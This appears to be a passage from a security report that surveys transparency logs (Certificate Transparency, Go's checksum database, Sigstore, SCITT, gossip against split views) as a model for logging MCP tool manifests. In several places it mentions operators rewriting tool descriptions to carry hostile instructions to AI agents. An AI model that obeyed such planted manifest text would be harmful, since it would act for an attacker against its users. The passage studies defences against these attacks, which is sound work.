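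DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion on 19 July. By 27 July it had revoked 332 fraudulent certificates, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), and believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed the certificate that the attacker later used, which came to light in late August when a Chrome user in Iran saw a warning and posted about it on a Google forum. The security training organization SANS noted that Chrome had extra protection for Gmail. This was a form of pinning, with a list of acceptable keys built into the browser, and most other websites had nothing like it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the intruder created it.

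Even then, nobody could list every certificate the intruder had issued. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 fraudulent certificates and said the list was not exhaustive. DigiNotar kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the files. The Google certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's records, so Prins concluded that there was no way to know how many other certificates were missing. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server normally returned "good" for a serial number it had no record of. From 1 September it returned "revoked" for those serial numbers instead.

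DigiNotar's software could also produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Industry standards therefore required the affected authorities to revoke all their certificates, including the genuine ones, and browser makers to stop trusting them.

Certificate Transparency was a response to DigiNotar and similar attacks, according to the project's own history, *Our Story*. A public log would have kept a copy of each certificate where the intruder could not delete it. If browsers had also refused unlogged certificates, the intruder would have had to log the Google certificate to use it, and Google could have found it in July.

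### A promise instead of a proof

Certificate authorities had little reason to cooperate. As Educated Guesswork points out, logging does little for an authority's customers, because an attacker can try to get a certificate in their name from a different authority. Logging mostly exposes the authority's mistakes. Google couldn't start by refusing every unlogged certificate, because Chrome would have stopped working with much of the web and people would have switched browsers. It needed most authorities to join first, so joining had to be easy.

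The biggest obstacle was delay. If a log published a new tree once a day and an authority had to wait for the inclusion proof before issuing a certificate, a website would wait 12 hours on average and up to 24. Authorities normally issue certificates within seconds. A site whose certificate had just expired could be unusable for a day.

The designers solved this with the signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a log's signed promise to add a certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The usual process has five steps:

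1. The authority prepares a precertificate, which contains the information that will be in the final certificate, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns an SCT at once, before it has added anything to its tree.
3. The authority puts the SCTs inside the certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. The website installs the certificate as usual and sends it to every browser that connects.
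5. The browser checks that each SCT has a valid signature from a log on its list.

The website's owner doesn't need to know that any of this happened. The check is fast because the browser doesn't contact the logs, and its median time in Chrome in 2018 was 1.1 milliseconds.

But the browser can't tell whether a log added the certificate as promised. A dishonest authority working with enough dishonest logs could issue a certificate that the victim's browser accepts but that never appears in any public tree. Browsers could ask for an inclusion proof later, but each request would reveal to the log which website the person was visiting. According to Educated Guesswork, no major browser was known to check inclusion proofs by default in 2023, although Chrome does look up a small sample of SCTs afterwards.

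A log for tool manifests might not need this compromise. A publisher who rewrites a description can usually wait a few minutes for the inclusion proof before releasing the new version. That delay could be a problem for an urgent security fix.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google launched the first logs in March 2013 and filled them with certificates that its web crawler had already found. The specification, RFC 6962, followed in June. Browsers then took more than a decade to make logging nearly universal.

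| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes RFC 6962 |
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome's rule for extended-validation certificates |
| 1 June 2016 | Chrome's rule for new certificates from Symantec |
| 30 April 2018 | Chrome's rule for all certificates issued after this date, enforced from late July |
| 15 October 2018 | Apple's rule for all certificates issued after this date |
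| 4 February 2025 | Firefox announces enforcement on desktop computers |
| 15 June 2026 | Google's rule that authorities must log before they issue |

Chrome began with extended-validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the legal identity of the website's owner. Chrome used to display the owner's name beside the web address. From early 2015 it hid the name if the certificate didn't have the required SCTs, but the site still worked. According to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019), Google announced the plan in September 2013, and most authorities waited until the month before the deadline to comply. Chrome exempted older certificates that were already in a log. At first these accounted for more than 70% of connections that used extended validation, so without the exemption most of those connections would have immediately stopped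 showing the owner's name.

The next rule applied only to Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. After Symantec issued certificates improperly, Chrome required it to log every certificate it issued after 1 June 2016. This time Chrome blocked connections that didn't comply. Outsiders could now see every new certificate that Symantec issued for use in Chrome. Certificate Transparency's timeline records, in its entry for September 2017, that the logs had shown thousands of improperly issued Symantec certificates. All the major platforms eventually stopped trusting the company's certificates.

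The general rule of 2018 exempted older certificates to avoid breaking sites, but this let an authority escape the rule by backdating a new certificate. The concern was realistic, since the logs had already exposed backdated certificates from WoSign, a Chinese authority. The loophole closed as the older certificates expired.

Apple's rule came next and covered every certificate issued after 15 October 2018 by an authority on Apple's list. Spann and Basile (2018) told authorities about it in advance in *Apple Program Updates*. Firefox took far longer. Its developers had an experimental version in 2018 but kept it switched off, partly because it slowed the browser. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms starting with version 135*, announced enforcement almost seven years after Chrome's general rule. Firefox for Android followed in version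 145, according to Mozilla's developer documentation. Firefox users probably benefited in the meantime, because authorities were already logging certificates to satisfy Chrome and Apple, but Firefox would still have accepted an unlogged one.

Throughout this period, Chrome's rules allowed authorities to issue unlogged certificates. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* states that doing so is not misissuance, but that the certificates will fail in Chrome. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) changed this for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Since 15 June 2026, they must send every precertificate for a website to at least one recognized log before they issue the certificate. The policy recommends, but does not require, logging the final certificate within 24 hours. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, incorrectly told its customers that Google required both.

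On 1 June, DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging. Some had opted out to keep domain names private, for instance for branding or network security. DigiCert now advises them to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default. A similar conflict could arise with tool manifests, since companies may not want to publish descriptions of their internal tools.

The new rule matters because some software doesn't check SCTs, and even Chrome stops requiring them if it hasn't been able to update its list of logs for 70 days. An honest authority will now log certificates meant for software that doesn't check, too. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would ignore the rule, so the main protection still comes from browsers refusing unlogged certificates.

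### Did the rules break websites?

Stark and colleagues studied usage statistics from Chrome, which had more than two billion installations, and error reports from users who had agreed to send them. They also examined web-crawler records for three lists of websites, the contents of 36 logs, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general rule, 63.2% of secure connections already met Chrome's conditions. By the week ending 2 September, Chrome required compliance for 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. But the failures made up 3.4% of all certificate errors on main pages, up from 0.02% in February. Eight of the ten websites that caused the most errors that week belonged to governments, and all ten sent no SCTs.

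An earlier problem arose because Symantec let customers remove full domain names from what it sent to the logs, an option meant for private internal sites. Several popular public websites had selected the option by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. In early September 2016, shortly after Chrome began enforcing the Symantec rule, errors related to Certificate Transparency made up 1.2% of all certificate errors. Most of the sites corrected the mistake quickly, and by mid-October the share had fallen to 0.3%.

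In the September 2018 data, users clicked through 49.0% of Certificate Transparency warnings, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. In 60% of the forum threads, people tried or suggested the wrong fix, or credited something unrelated. Some disabled their antivirus software. In 19%, they noted that the site worked in another browser. The forum users were a small, self-selected group, and many were reacting to a Chrome bug that showed false warnings. The click-through figures don't have that weakness, and they fit the evidence on approval fatigue among users of coding agents. Clients would protect people better by refusing an unlogged manifest than by asking them about it, but they can only refuse if honest publishers almost never fail the check.

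### Why so many websites complied

Stark and colleagues mainly credit Certificate Transparency's success to the fact that a few certificate authorities could do the work for everyone. They contrast this with HTTP Public Key Pinning, which let site owners specify which keys browsers should accept for their sites. Owners found it very hard to set up correctly, few used it, and Google decided to remove it from Chrome. Certificate Transparency required no work from site owners. Even so, among the 10,000 most popular websites, only 54.0% of those with a valid certificate complied in January 2018. Of the compliant sites, 42.4% had certificates from Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for many sites and logged all their certificates, though browsers didn't require this for most of them. Another 26.8% had Symantec certificates.

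Tool manifests have no equivalent of a certificate authority, since the operators of many thousands of servers publish their manifests directly. Registries, package indexes and hosting companies could perhaps log manifests on behalf of many operators, as Cloudflare did for its customers. The history of key pinning suggests that few operators would log their manifests if each had to do it separately.

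Stark and colleagues also credit gradual enforcement. The mistake with Symantec's certificates would have affected many more people if Chrome had applied its rule to several authorities at once. A third reason is that browser makers could write their own policies. When a log failed, Chrome could stop accepting the log's new SCTs but keep accepting its old ones, so working websites didn't suddenly break.

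The paper expresses doubt that Certificate Transparency would have spread so widely without large companies such as Google and Cloudflare. Six of its eight authors worked at Google and a seventh at Cloudflare, so they were assessing their own employers' project. Still, the timing supports their view, since most certificate authorities acted only when a Chrome deadline was a month away. It's harder to say how much each of the other reasons contributed, because this is a single case and the paper compares it only briefly with key pinning.

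Their study measured adoption and errors but did not test how many attacks the system prevented. Educated Guesswork is very critical of the design but still calls the system exceedingly useful, and reports that it helped uncover serious incidents that led browsers to stop trusting several certificate authorities. Many problems with certificates are honest mistakes, which outsiders can find in the logs even if no browser ever checks an SCT.

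### What it takes to keep a log running

*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) summarizes what Chrome expects of a log. It must be available 99% of the time, add certificates by the promised deadline, and never publish inconsistent trees. Experienced companies have failed to meet these requirements. In February 2017, after an outage at Amazon's cloud service, a log run by Venafi published a tree built from an outdated backup that was inconsistent with an earlier tree. In August 2023, one of DigiCert's logs had to be retired because a single bit had flipped in one entry. That November, an outage at Cloudflare prevented thousands of certificates from being added to a log within the 24-hour deadline.

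The strictness that makes a log trustworthy also makes it fragile. Once the operator has signed the root, correcting a flipped bit, which would be trivial in an ordinary database, looks the same as tampering with the entry.

A log's failure can affect websites because their certificates contain its SCTs. If a browser stops accepting those SCTs, some sites need new certificates. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified one particular pair of logs in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have had certificates that no longer complied.

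Browsers therefore require SCTs from more than one log, which also makes it harder for a dishonest authority to find enough log operators to collude with. Chrome at first required at least one SCT from a Google log and one from a log run by somebody else. It dropped the requirement for a Google log in April 2022, after it began checking samples of SCTs (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Under Chrome's current policy, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs SCTs from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs SCTs from three. At least two different operators must run those logs.

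Each browser maker sets its own rule, which also causes mistakes. Apple began requiring a third SCT for longer-lived certificates on 21 April 2021. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) reports that the certificate authority learned two days later that it had issued certificates with only two SCTs, and that connections using them failed on Apple devices.

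Browsers never look at the Merkle tree, but it has helped expose a faulty log. Monitoring software run by an outside researcher noticed Venafi's contradictory trees, and Chrome stopped trusting the log from that point on. A plain published list would have given the researcher no signed roots to prove the contradiction. Educated Guesswork therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the tree is mostly not worth the trouble because logs could simply sign and publish each certificate. That would be much easier to run and, in its view, about as safe for users in practice. Keeler, who announced Firefox's enforcement, didn't fundamentally disagree, and wrote that it helps that a browser can treat SCTs as counter-signatures and ignore the tree.

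### The move to static logs

By 2025 the original design had become too expensive for Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues most of the web's publicly trusted certificates. It was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the annual cloud cost of its logs at close to a million dollars. Each log covered certificates that expired within a six-month period and needed a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. Downloading a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When operators limited download speeds to prevent this, monitors took longer to find bad certificates.

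Filippo Valsorda, whose keyserver appears in the previous section, proposed the static log in 2023 as a design that is cheaper to run. A static log stores its tree as ordinary files called tiles, each holding up to 256 digests or certificates. Full tiles don't change, so any web server or storage service can deliver copies, and the operator doesn't need a large database to compute an answer to each request. The log reader's software assembles the proofs from the tiles.

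In Sunlight, Valsorda's implementation, the log adds a certificate to its tree before it returns the SCT. The authority waits slightly longer, but the log can't miss the deadline for adding the certificate because it is already in the tree. Browsers still check only the signature, so they can't tell whether a dishonest operator skipped this step. Each SCT also includes the entry's position in the tree, which would make it easier for browsers to check inclusion in future.

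McPherrin reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that Let's Encrypt tested three such logs for a year with all of its own certificates, and that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each log. Valsorda estimated that his log would cost about $10,000 a year. McPherrin expected the Let's Encrypt logs to cost more than that but far less than the old ones. A log of tool manifests should be cheaper still, at least at first, because there are far fewer manifests than certificates.

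Chrome began accepting SCTs from static logs in March 2025, but only if each certificate also had one from an older log (DeBlasio, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, 2025). The software was new, so several static logs might have failed at the same time, and monitors that didn't yet support the new format would have missed certificates. Static logs must make each entry available within one minute, while older logs usually have 24 hours. By November 2025 three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted, and DeBlasio proposed dropping the condition in mid-March 2026 at the earliest (*Discussion*, 2025). Chrome's current policy doesn't mention the condition, so Google has most likely dropped it.

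Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its older logs at the end of November 2025 and planned to shut them down at the end of February 2026. Website owners and their visitors didn't have to do anything, but anyone who monitored the logs had to update their software.

A more radical proposal, Merkle Tree Certificates, would replace both today's certificates and the separate logs. A certificate authority would put the certificates it issues into a Merkle tree, and the website would send an inclusion proof that the browser could check against a root it already had. That would restore the check that Certificate Transparency dropped to win the authorities' support. Educated Guesswork notes that the proposal keeps the web's basic trust arrangement, so certificate authorities would still decide who controls a domain.

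## What do the logs for software record, and who checks them?

The Go programming language has the closest working precedent for a log of tool manifests. Its log records a digest for each public version of each module (a bundle of reusable Go code). The `go` command, which developers use to download modules, looks up that digest by default and refuses code that doesn't match. Module authors don't have to do anything. Sigstore and SCITT, which cover many kinds of software, instead record statements that publishers sign.

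### How Go checks a download

Go has no central store where authors upload their modules. Developers fetch a module from wherever its author keeps it, often GitHub, much as an agent fetches a manifest from whoever runs the server. At first the `go` command relied on pinning. It saved each module's digest in a file called `go.sum` and raised an error if a later download differed, but it accepted the first download without checking it. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) argued that the unchecked first download was a serious gap because developers download new versions so often.

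The proposal for Go's checksum database describes one public `go.sum` file for everybody, kept in a transparency log. It defines a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Under this definition, authors don't need signing keys, and even an author can't change a version after its release. The definition doesn't cover whether the code is safe.

When a developer adds a module or upgrades to a new version, the check has five steps:

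1. The `go` command downloads the code and computes its digest.
2. It asks the log for the entry under that module's name and version.
3. If there is no entry yet, the log's server fetches the module itself and adds one.
4. The command checks that the entry is in the log's signed tree, and that this tree extends the last one it saved.
5. It compares the two digests, and stops if they differ.

Google runs the log, and the `go` command has used it by default since version 1.13, according to Go's page about the service. A developer whose `go.sum` file is up to date doesn't contact the log, which limits what Google learns about the modules people use.

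The check also catches changes that authors make without bad intent. In August 2021 a user asked why a module produced a security error. Conrod (2021), in *go.sum security error*, replied that the error was correct. The author had apparently released version 1.1.1 and then moved that label to different code, while the log still held the original digest.

Go's log doesn't depend on authors to submit entries, so its method would suit MCP servers, which have many separate operators. But the method relies on each version number always referring to the same code. A tool manifest has no version number, and the server's operator may reword it at any time, so a log that fetched manifests this way could record a change, but the change alone wouldn't be evidence of a violation.

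### When an entry is missing

Cox and Valsorda made the `go` command stop a download if its log entry is missing. Otherwise, an attacker could block access to the log and every download would look genuine. Companies with private modules must therefore list them as exceptions before the command will accept them.

In 2026 the Go project disclosed a bug that had undermined this rule. The `go` command treated a module as verified if the log's reply arrived normally but contained no entry for that module. Some developers download modules through a proxy, a server that stores copies and can also relay replies from the log. A hostile proxy could use the bug to supply altered modules or an altered copy of the Go tools. Go versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 fixed the bug.

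The Go Security team's *Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/mod* (2026) announced two more flaws in August. One let a hostile proxy forge parts of the tree, and the other let a hostile log and proxy together supply code that wasn't in the log. Nobody could have detected either attack by examining the log. Vulners' *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* reports a related bug that could let Cosign, a signing program from the Sigstore project, accept a log entry about different software.

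All four bugs were in the client's checks, and the mathematics of the Merkle tree was sound. Go's developers had years of experience with this code, so agent clients would probably have similar bugs when they first started checking a log.

### Who reads Go's log

Andrew Ayer, a developer who also monitors Certificate Transparency logs, has run an independent auditor called Source Spotter since 2020. It checks for inconsistent trees and module versions with more than one digest. Valsorda notes that Source Spotter and another service, gopherwatch, can also alert authors to new entries for their modules.

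Google also uses the log for the Go toolchain, the programs that turn Go code into something a computer can run. Anyone who builds a recent toolchain from the same source code gets the same file, byte for byte. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) describes a service that rebuilds each toolchain and compares its digest with the one in the log. By 29 October 2025, the service had reproduced every toolchain since Go 1.21.0, 2,672 in total.

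Google could still have cheated by giving Source Spotter, and nobody else, source code with a backdoor, because the rebuilt file would have matched. Ayer therefore publishes the digests of the source code that Source Spotter uses, so that others can check their own copies against them. Ayer also found an entry for a Go version with an invalid number, 1.9.2rc2, which Google had released by mistake and can't remove.

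A computer can do all of Ayer's checks because each one compares bytes. Nobody can rebuild a tool description from a more basic source, so a monitor of manifests would have to judge the text.

### The fake BoltDB module

BoltDB (`github.com/boltdb/bolt`) is a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reported on 4 February 2025 that somebody had published an imitation at `github.com/boltdb-go/bolt`, with a backdoor that gave the attacker control of any computer running it. Boychenko works for Socket, which sells software for finding malicious packages.

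Google's module mirror, the proxy that the `go` command uses by default, stored the malicious version 1.3.1 in November 2021. The attacker then moved the version label on GitHub to clean code, so people who inspected the repository saw a harmless module even though the mirror still delivered the malicious copy to anyone who installed it. The attack went unnoticed for more than three years. The mirror was still serving the malicious copy when Boychenko's report came out, and Socket had asked for its removal. The next day, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed all versions of the module as malicious.

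Boychenko described the attack as an abuse of the mirror's permanent storage, though he still considers fixed versions a net benefit for security. Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, attributes the weakness to GitHub's web pages, which don't show the code verified against the log. Valsorda's explanation is better because, without the mirror, the `go` command would have fetched the clean code from GitHub, found that its digest didn't match the log, and stopped.

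The log therefore held evidence of the swap. Anyone who computed the digest of the code on GitHub would have found the mismatch, but apparently nobody did. The log records only digests, so it couldn't show that the original code was malicious. Source Spotter found no conflicting digests, because the log had just one for that version. An alert for new versions of the real BoltDB wouldn't have helped, because the imitation had a different name. Socket found the backdoor with an AI scanner that reads the contents of packages.

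The attacker replaced malicious code with clean code. A rug pull does the reverse, and Go's log would have worked well against one. If the attacker had released a clean version 1.3.1 and later put the backdoor under the same number, the `go` command would have refused the new code. The attacker would have had to release the backdoor under a new number, such as 1.3.2, with its own public log entry.

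A server's operator could publish harmless tool manifests in a repository and send different ones to agents, so a reviewer has to read the text whose digest the client checks. That text also has to remain available. Go keeps a module's digest in the log after the module has left the mirror, so an investigator might find the digest of a malicious version but no copy of the code.

Valsorda and colleagues are working on a command, `go mod verify -tag`, that compares a local copy of a repository with the log. Authors could also use it to check that the log has the right digest for their own code.

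### Sigstore and the Rekor log

Go's log doesn't record who released a module. Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, does record this, and its users don't have to protect a private key for years. It works as follows:

1. A developer, or the automated system that builds the software, proves its identity through an existing account, for example with GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a new public key.
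3. The signing program uses the matching private key to sign the software's digest.
4. It sends the signature and the details needed to check it to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. The publisher distributes the signature, the certificate and Rekor's inclusion proof with the software.

The user's program can then check everything offline. If users require a Rekor entry, someone who takes over a developer's GitHub account has to leave a public trace, which the developer can find with a program called rekor-monitor.

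Many publishers sign an attestation, a statement about the software, such as which source code and build process produced it. Steindler reports in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that attestations helped people respond when attackers compromised Ultralytics, an AI package on the Python index PyPI, in December 2024.

Sigstore opened the first public log for version 2 of Rekor in October 2025. It stores its tree in tiles, like the newer certificate logs, which makes it cheaper to run. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the log takes a few seconds to reply because it adds the entry to the tree before returning an inclusion proof. The operators plan to start new logs periodically and freeze the old ones. They also planned to add witnesses.

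Version 2 no longer supplies a signed time for each entry, so a publisher needs a separate timestamp service to prove that the certificate was still valid at the time of signing. It also no longer has a search index, so developers who want to find entries under their own names must read through the log or use a monitor.

Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but later announced that its public service would keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 would break some existing client programs, as will a coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. Publishers can still choose version 2.

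### How many packages have attestations?

npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, has supported attestations built on Sigstore since April 2023, according to *Are we attested yet?*. Sigstore lists Homebrew (May 2024), PyPI (November 2024), Maven Central (January 2025) and NVIDIA's catalog of AI models (July 2025) among the later adopters.

Most packages still have no attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io, the index for the Rust language, and found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their latest release. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of all uploads in 2025 had one. This share is probably higher mainly because active projects upload often, while many packages haven't changed in years.

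PyPI (2024) checks every attestation when it arrives and rejects any that fail. But authors don't have to provide one, so an attacker with a stolen password could upload a package without one, and it would look like most other packages. npm's users can check attestations by running `npm audit signatures`, but few are likely to do so each time they install something. Chrome made SCTs compulsory, but package indexes can't easily do the same with attestations while more than nine in ten packages would fail.

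### SCITT and its receipts

In 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general design for such logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, specifies the design. A publisher, called an issuer, signs a statement about a product. The statement can be anything, such as a list of a program's components or the result of a security test.

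The issuer sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets out what it accepts. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is there. The issuer can attach the receipt to the statement, and a user who has the service's public key can check both offline. The specification's example receipt comes from a log with eight entries and contains three digests, like the inclusion proof for `get_weather`.

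In Certificate Transparency, an SCT is only a log's promise to add a certificate, whereas a SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt. Birkholz and colleagues obscure this important difference when they describe Certificate Transparency as an instance of SCITT, with SCTs in roughly the role of receipts.

The service must also put its registration policy in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. Auditors can then check whether the service accepted anything its own rules excluded. However, the policy may be very loose, and even under a strict one, registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, not that the statement is true.

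Issuers can also withhold statements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise users to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust, but SCITT can't force them to. SCITT lets an issuer log only a digest if the content is large or sensitive.

One provision fits poorly with an append-only log. If someone steals a service's receipt-signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This could remove forged entries, but it could also remove honest issuers' recent entries, and a dishonest operator could claim a theft to justify deleting entries.

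The SCITT specification doesn't define how programs communicate with a service. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), a draft from May, would supply a standard web interface. Microsoft already runs a log for signed code whose receipts follow SCITT, and several proposed logs for AI agents also build on SCITT.

### How the four systems compare

| | Certificate Transparency | Go checksum database | Sigstore | SCITT |
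|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits entries? | Usually the certificate authority | Nobody; the log's server fetches modules when someone asks for them | The developer or build system | The issuer, or someone acting for it |
| Is the publisher separate from the log's operator? | Usually | Authors are separate, but the operator creates the entries | Usually | The specification allows either |
| What does the client check? | A promise (SCT) | An inclusion proof | An inclusion proof | A receipt with an inclusion proof |
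| What happens if an entry is missing? | Major browsers refuse the certificate | The `go` command stops | It depends on the user's program; often nothing | Users should refuse, but set their own rules |

Go's system protects users best by default, because one organization controls both the log and the program that nearly every Go developer uses. Chrome gave Google a similar advantage with certificates. MCP has many competing clients, so no single developer could make them all check a log.

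### What ToolHive checks for MCP servers

Some users of MCP servers already benefit from Sigstore. ToolHive, a program from the security company Stacklok, runs each server in a container, which limits the server's access to the rest of the computer. Each server comes as a container image, a file with the program and everything it needs. According to Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, ToolHive checks the images of servers in its own registry. It computes the image's digest, finds the signatures and attestations for it, and checks that they match the expected source code and build process.

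For GitHub's MCP server, the registry specifies the repository, the build workflow, the type of machine that ran it and the issuer of the identity behind the certificate. An altered image that an attacker built elsewhere would fail this check. By default, though, ToolHive warns the user but still runs the server. Stacklok recommends the stricter setting, which blocks the server, for production.

ToolHive's provenance check covers tool manifests only indirectly. If the descriptions are part of the program, changing them requires a new image with a different digest. But a new image from the official build process would pass even if its descriptions contained hostile instructions, because the check doesn't examine the text. A program could also download its descriptions from elsewhere after it starts.

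The operator of a remote server runs the program and sends users only its replies, so users have no image to check. The operator can therefore rewrite a tool description without affecting any signature or log entry for the published software.

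## What stops a log from showing different histories to different people?

A Merkle tree alone doesn't stop a log's operator from showing different histories to different people, which is called a split view. It can be detected only by comparing what those people received. They can do this afterwards by exchanging checkpoints or SCTs, which is called gossip, or independent witnesses can check each checkpoint before clients accept it. Browsers never widely adopted gossip, and Chrome instead checks a small sample of SCTs with Google's help. Witnesses would suit agent tools better, but several of the public ones are still test services.

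### Two checkpoints from the same log

Suppose Alice uses `get_weather`, and Bob, who publishes it, reads the log to look for versions he didn't write. Both saved the same checkpoint when the log had six entries. The log's operator is working with an attacker and prepares two versions of entry 6. Alice's is a hostile manifest for `get_weather`, and Bob's is a harmless manifest for an unrelated tool. All the other entries are the same, but the digest that covers entries 6 and 7 now has two values, N67a for Alice and N67b for Bob. The operator signs two checkpoints, both for eight entries, with these roots:

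```
Alice's root = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || SHA-256(0x01 || N45 || N67a))
Bob's root   = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || SHA-256(0x01 || N45 || N67b))
```

Alice and Bob run all their checks, and every check passes. Alice's client receives the hostile manifest with an inclusion proof (L7, N45 and N0123), and the root it computes from them matches the one in her checkpoint. It also receives a consistency proof, which correctly shows that the first six entries haven't changed. Bob's consistency proof succeeds too. He also downloads all eight entries and recomputes the root, which matches his checkpoint.

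If Alice and Bob compare checkpoints, they will have proof that the operator signed two different roots for a log of eight entries. The comparison is harder if Bob's checkpoint already covers nine entries, because then the roots should differ even if the log were honest. They would have to ask the operator for a consistency proof from Alice's checkpoint to Bob's. No valid proof exists, but the operator can fail to reply, and *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) notes that outsiders may not be able to tell this from a network error.

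The operator can't end the deception without being detected either. Every later checkpoint it shows Alice has to extend the one she saved, so the operator has to maintain her version of the log for as long as her client keeps that checkpoint.

To show Alice a different history, an attacker needs the log's signing key or the operator's help, and control over which checkpoint reaches her. On the web, the attacker also needs a fraudulent certificate and enough cooperating logs to satisfy the browser's policy. With tool manifests, controlling Alice's checkpoint could be easy. If a tool server delivers the checkpoint and proofs with each manifest, whoever runs the server can choose what Alice receives without interfering with her network.

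### Three ways for browsers to gossip

In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Nordberg and colleagues propose three ways for browsers to get evidence to auditors, who check whether logs behave correctly.

In SCT Feedback, the browser stores the SCTs and certificates it receives from a website and returns them when it connects to that site again. The site passes them to auditors, who check whether the logs contain the certificates. This reveals nothing new to the site's owner, who can already see the visit, as long as the browser never sends the site another site's SCTs. But an attacker who intercepts the connection will receive the evidence in place of the real website. The browser therefore sends it again on later visits, so that the real site receives it if the attack ends. Nobody collects the evidence if the website's owner hasn't installed the necessary software.

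In STH Pollination, a browser leaves some of its checkpoints, or signed tree heads (STHs), with each participating website and picks up others, so a checkpoint from a split view should eventually reach an auditor. This can work even if only a minority of websites take part. However, a log could give one person a unique checkpoint, which websites could then use to track them. Browsers would therefore ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old and logs that issue more than one checkpoint an hour, which leaves at most 336 usable checkpoints per log. To detect an attack on its own user, a browser would also have to link each SCT to a checkpoint by fetching an inclusion proof. The request could reveal which site the person visited, and an attacker could block it.

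In the third and simplest mechanism, the Trusted Auditor Relationship, the browser sends its SCTs and checkpoints directly to an auditor the user trusts. This gives the auditor the user's browsing history, so Nordberg and colleagues consider informed consent essential and expect this mechanism to be the rarest. It suits web crawlers, which have no user to protect, and companies that already inspect their own networks. An attacker can block the connection to the auditor, but the browser will detect that no confirmation arrived and can keep the evidence for later.

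Browsers should send gossip over a connection they are already using to view the website, so that an attacker can't easily block the gossip without disrupting the visit. An attacker could also try to force the evidence out of a browser's limited storage by sending the browser many valid certificates. Nordberg and colleagues suggest deleting records at random when space runs out, so that the attacker can't be sure the evidence is gone. Checkpoints are easier to protect because all the recent ones from 20 logs would take up less than 7 megabytes.

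### How well would gossip work?

The best numbers for exchanging checkpoints through websites come from a simulation in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015), which presents two protocols. In the first, the browser and the website each keep the checkpoint with the most entries and swap it whenever they connect. If the two checkpoints differ in size, both sides ask the log for a consistency proof. In the second, they swap a pair of checkpoints and the proof that connects them, so they seldom have to ask the log for one.

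Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, based on a day of real connections from a Swiss academic network and on the 100 most popular sites in each country. They assumed that 0.1% of internet users, about 2.5 million people, gossiped and that the log issued a checkpoint every two hours.

| | First protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Gossiping clients with a checkpoint from the past day | 74.0% | 70.0% |
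| The same, if google.com is the only website that gossips | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Extra requests to the log, as a share of secure connections | 8.58% | 0.0058% |

Without gossip, fewer than 22% of clients had a checkpoint from the past day if they contacted the log only for certificates they hadn't seen before. The second protocol therefore spreads checkpoints nearly as well as the first with a tiny fraction of the overhead, and one very popular website could do most of the spreading. But the simulation measured how recent clients' checkpoints were, not how many attacks the protocols would catch. Chuat and colleagues argue that even a country that intercepted all its citizens' traffic would probably be caught, because somebody would travel abroad with a device and connect to an honest website. That is plausible when the target is a whole country, but a single victim might never leave the attacker's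 network.

*Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes another design, which doesn't require websites to change. Routers and other network equipment copy any unencrypted checkpoints that pass through them. A separate program, the challenger, then asks the log to prove that these checkpoints are consistent. It asks through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator can't tell which challenger is asking and send it a version of the log that matches its checkpoints.

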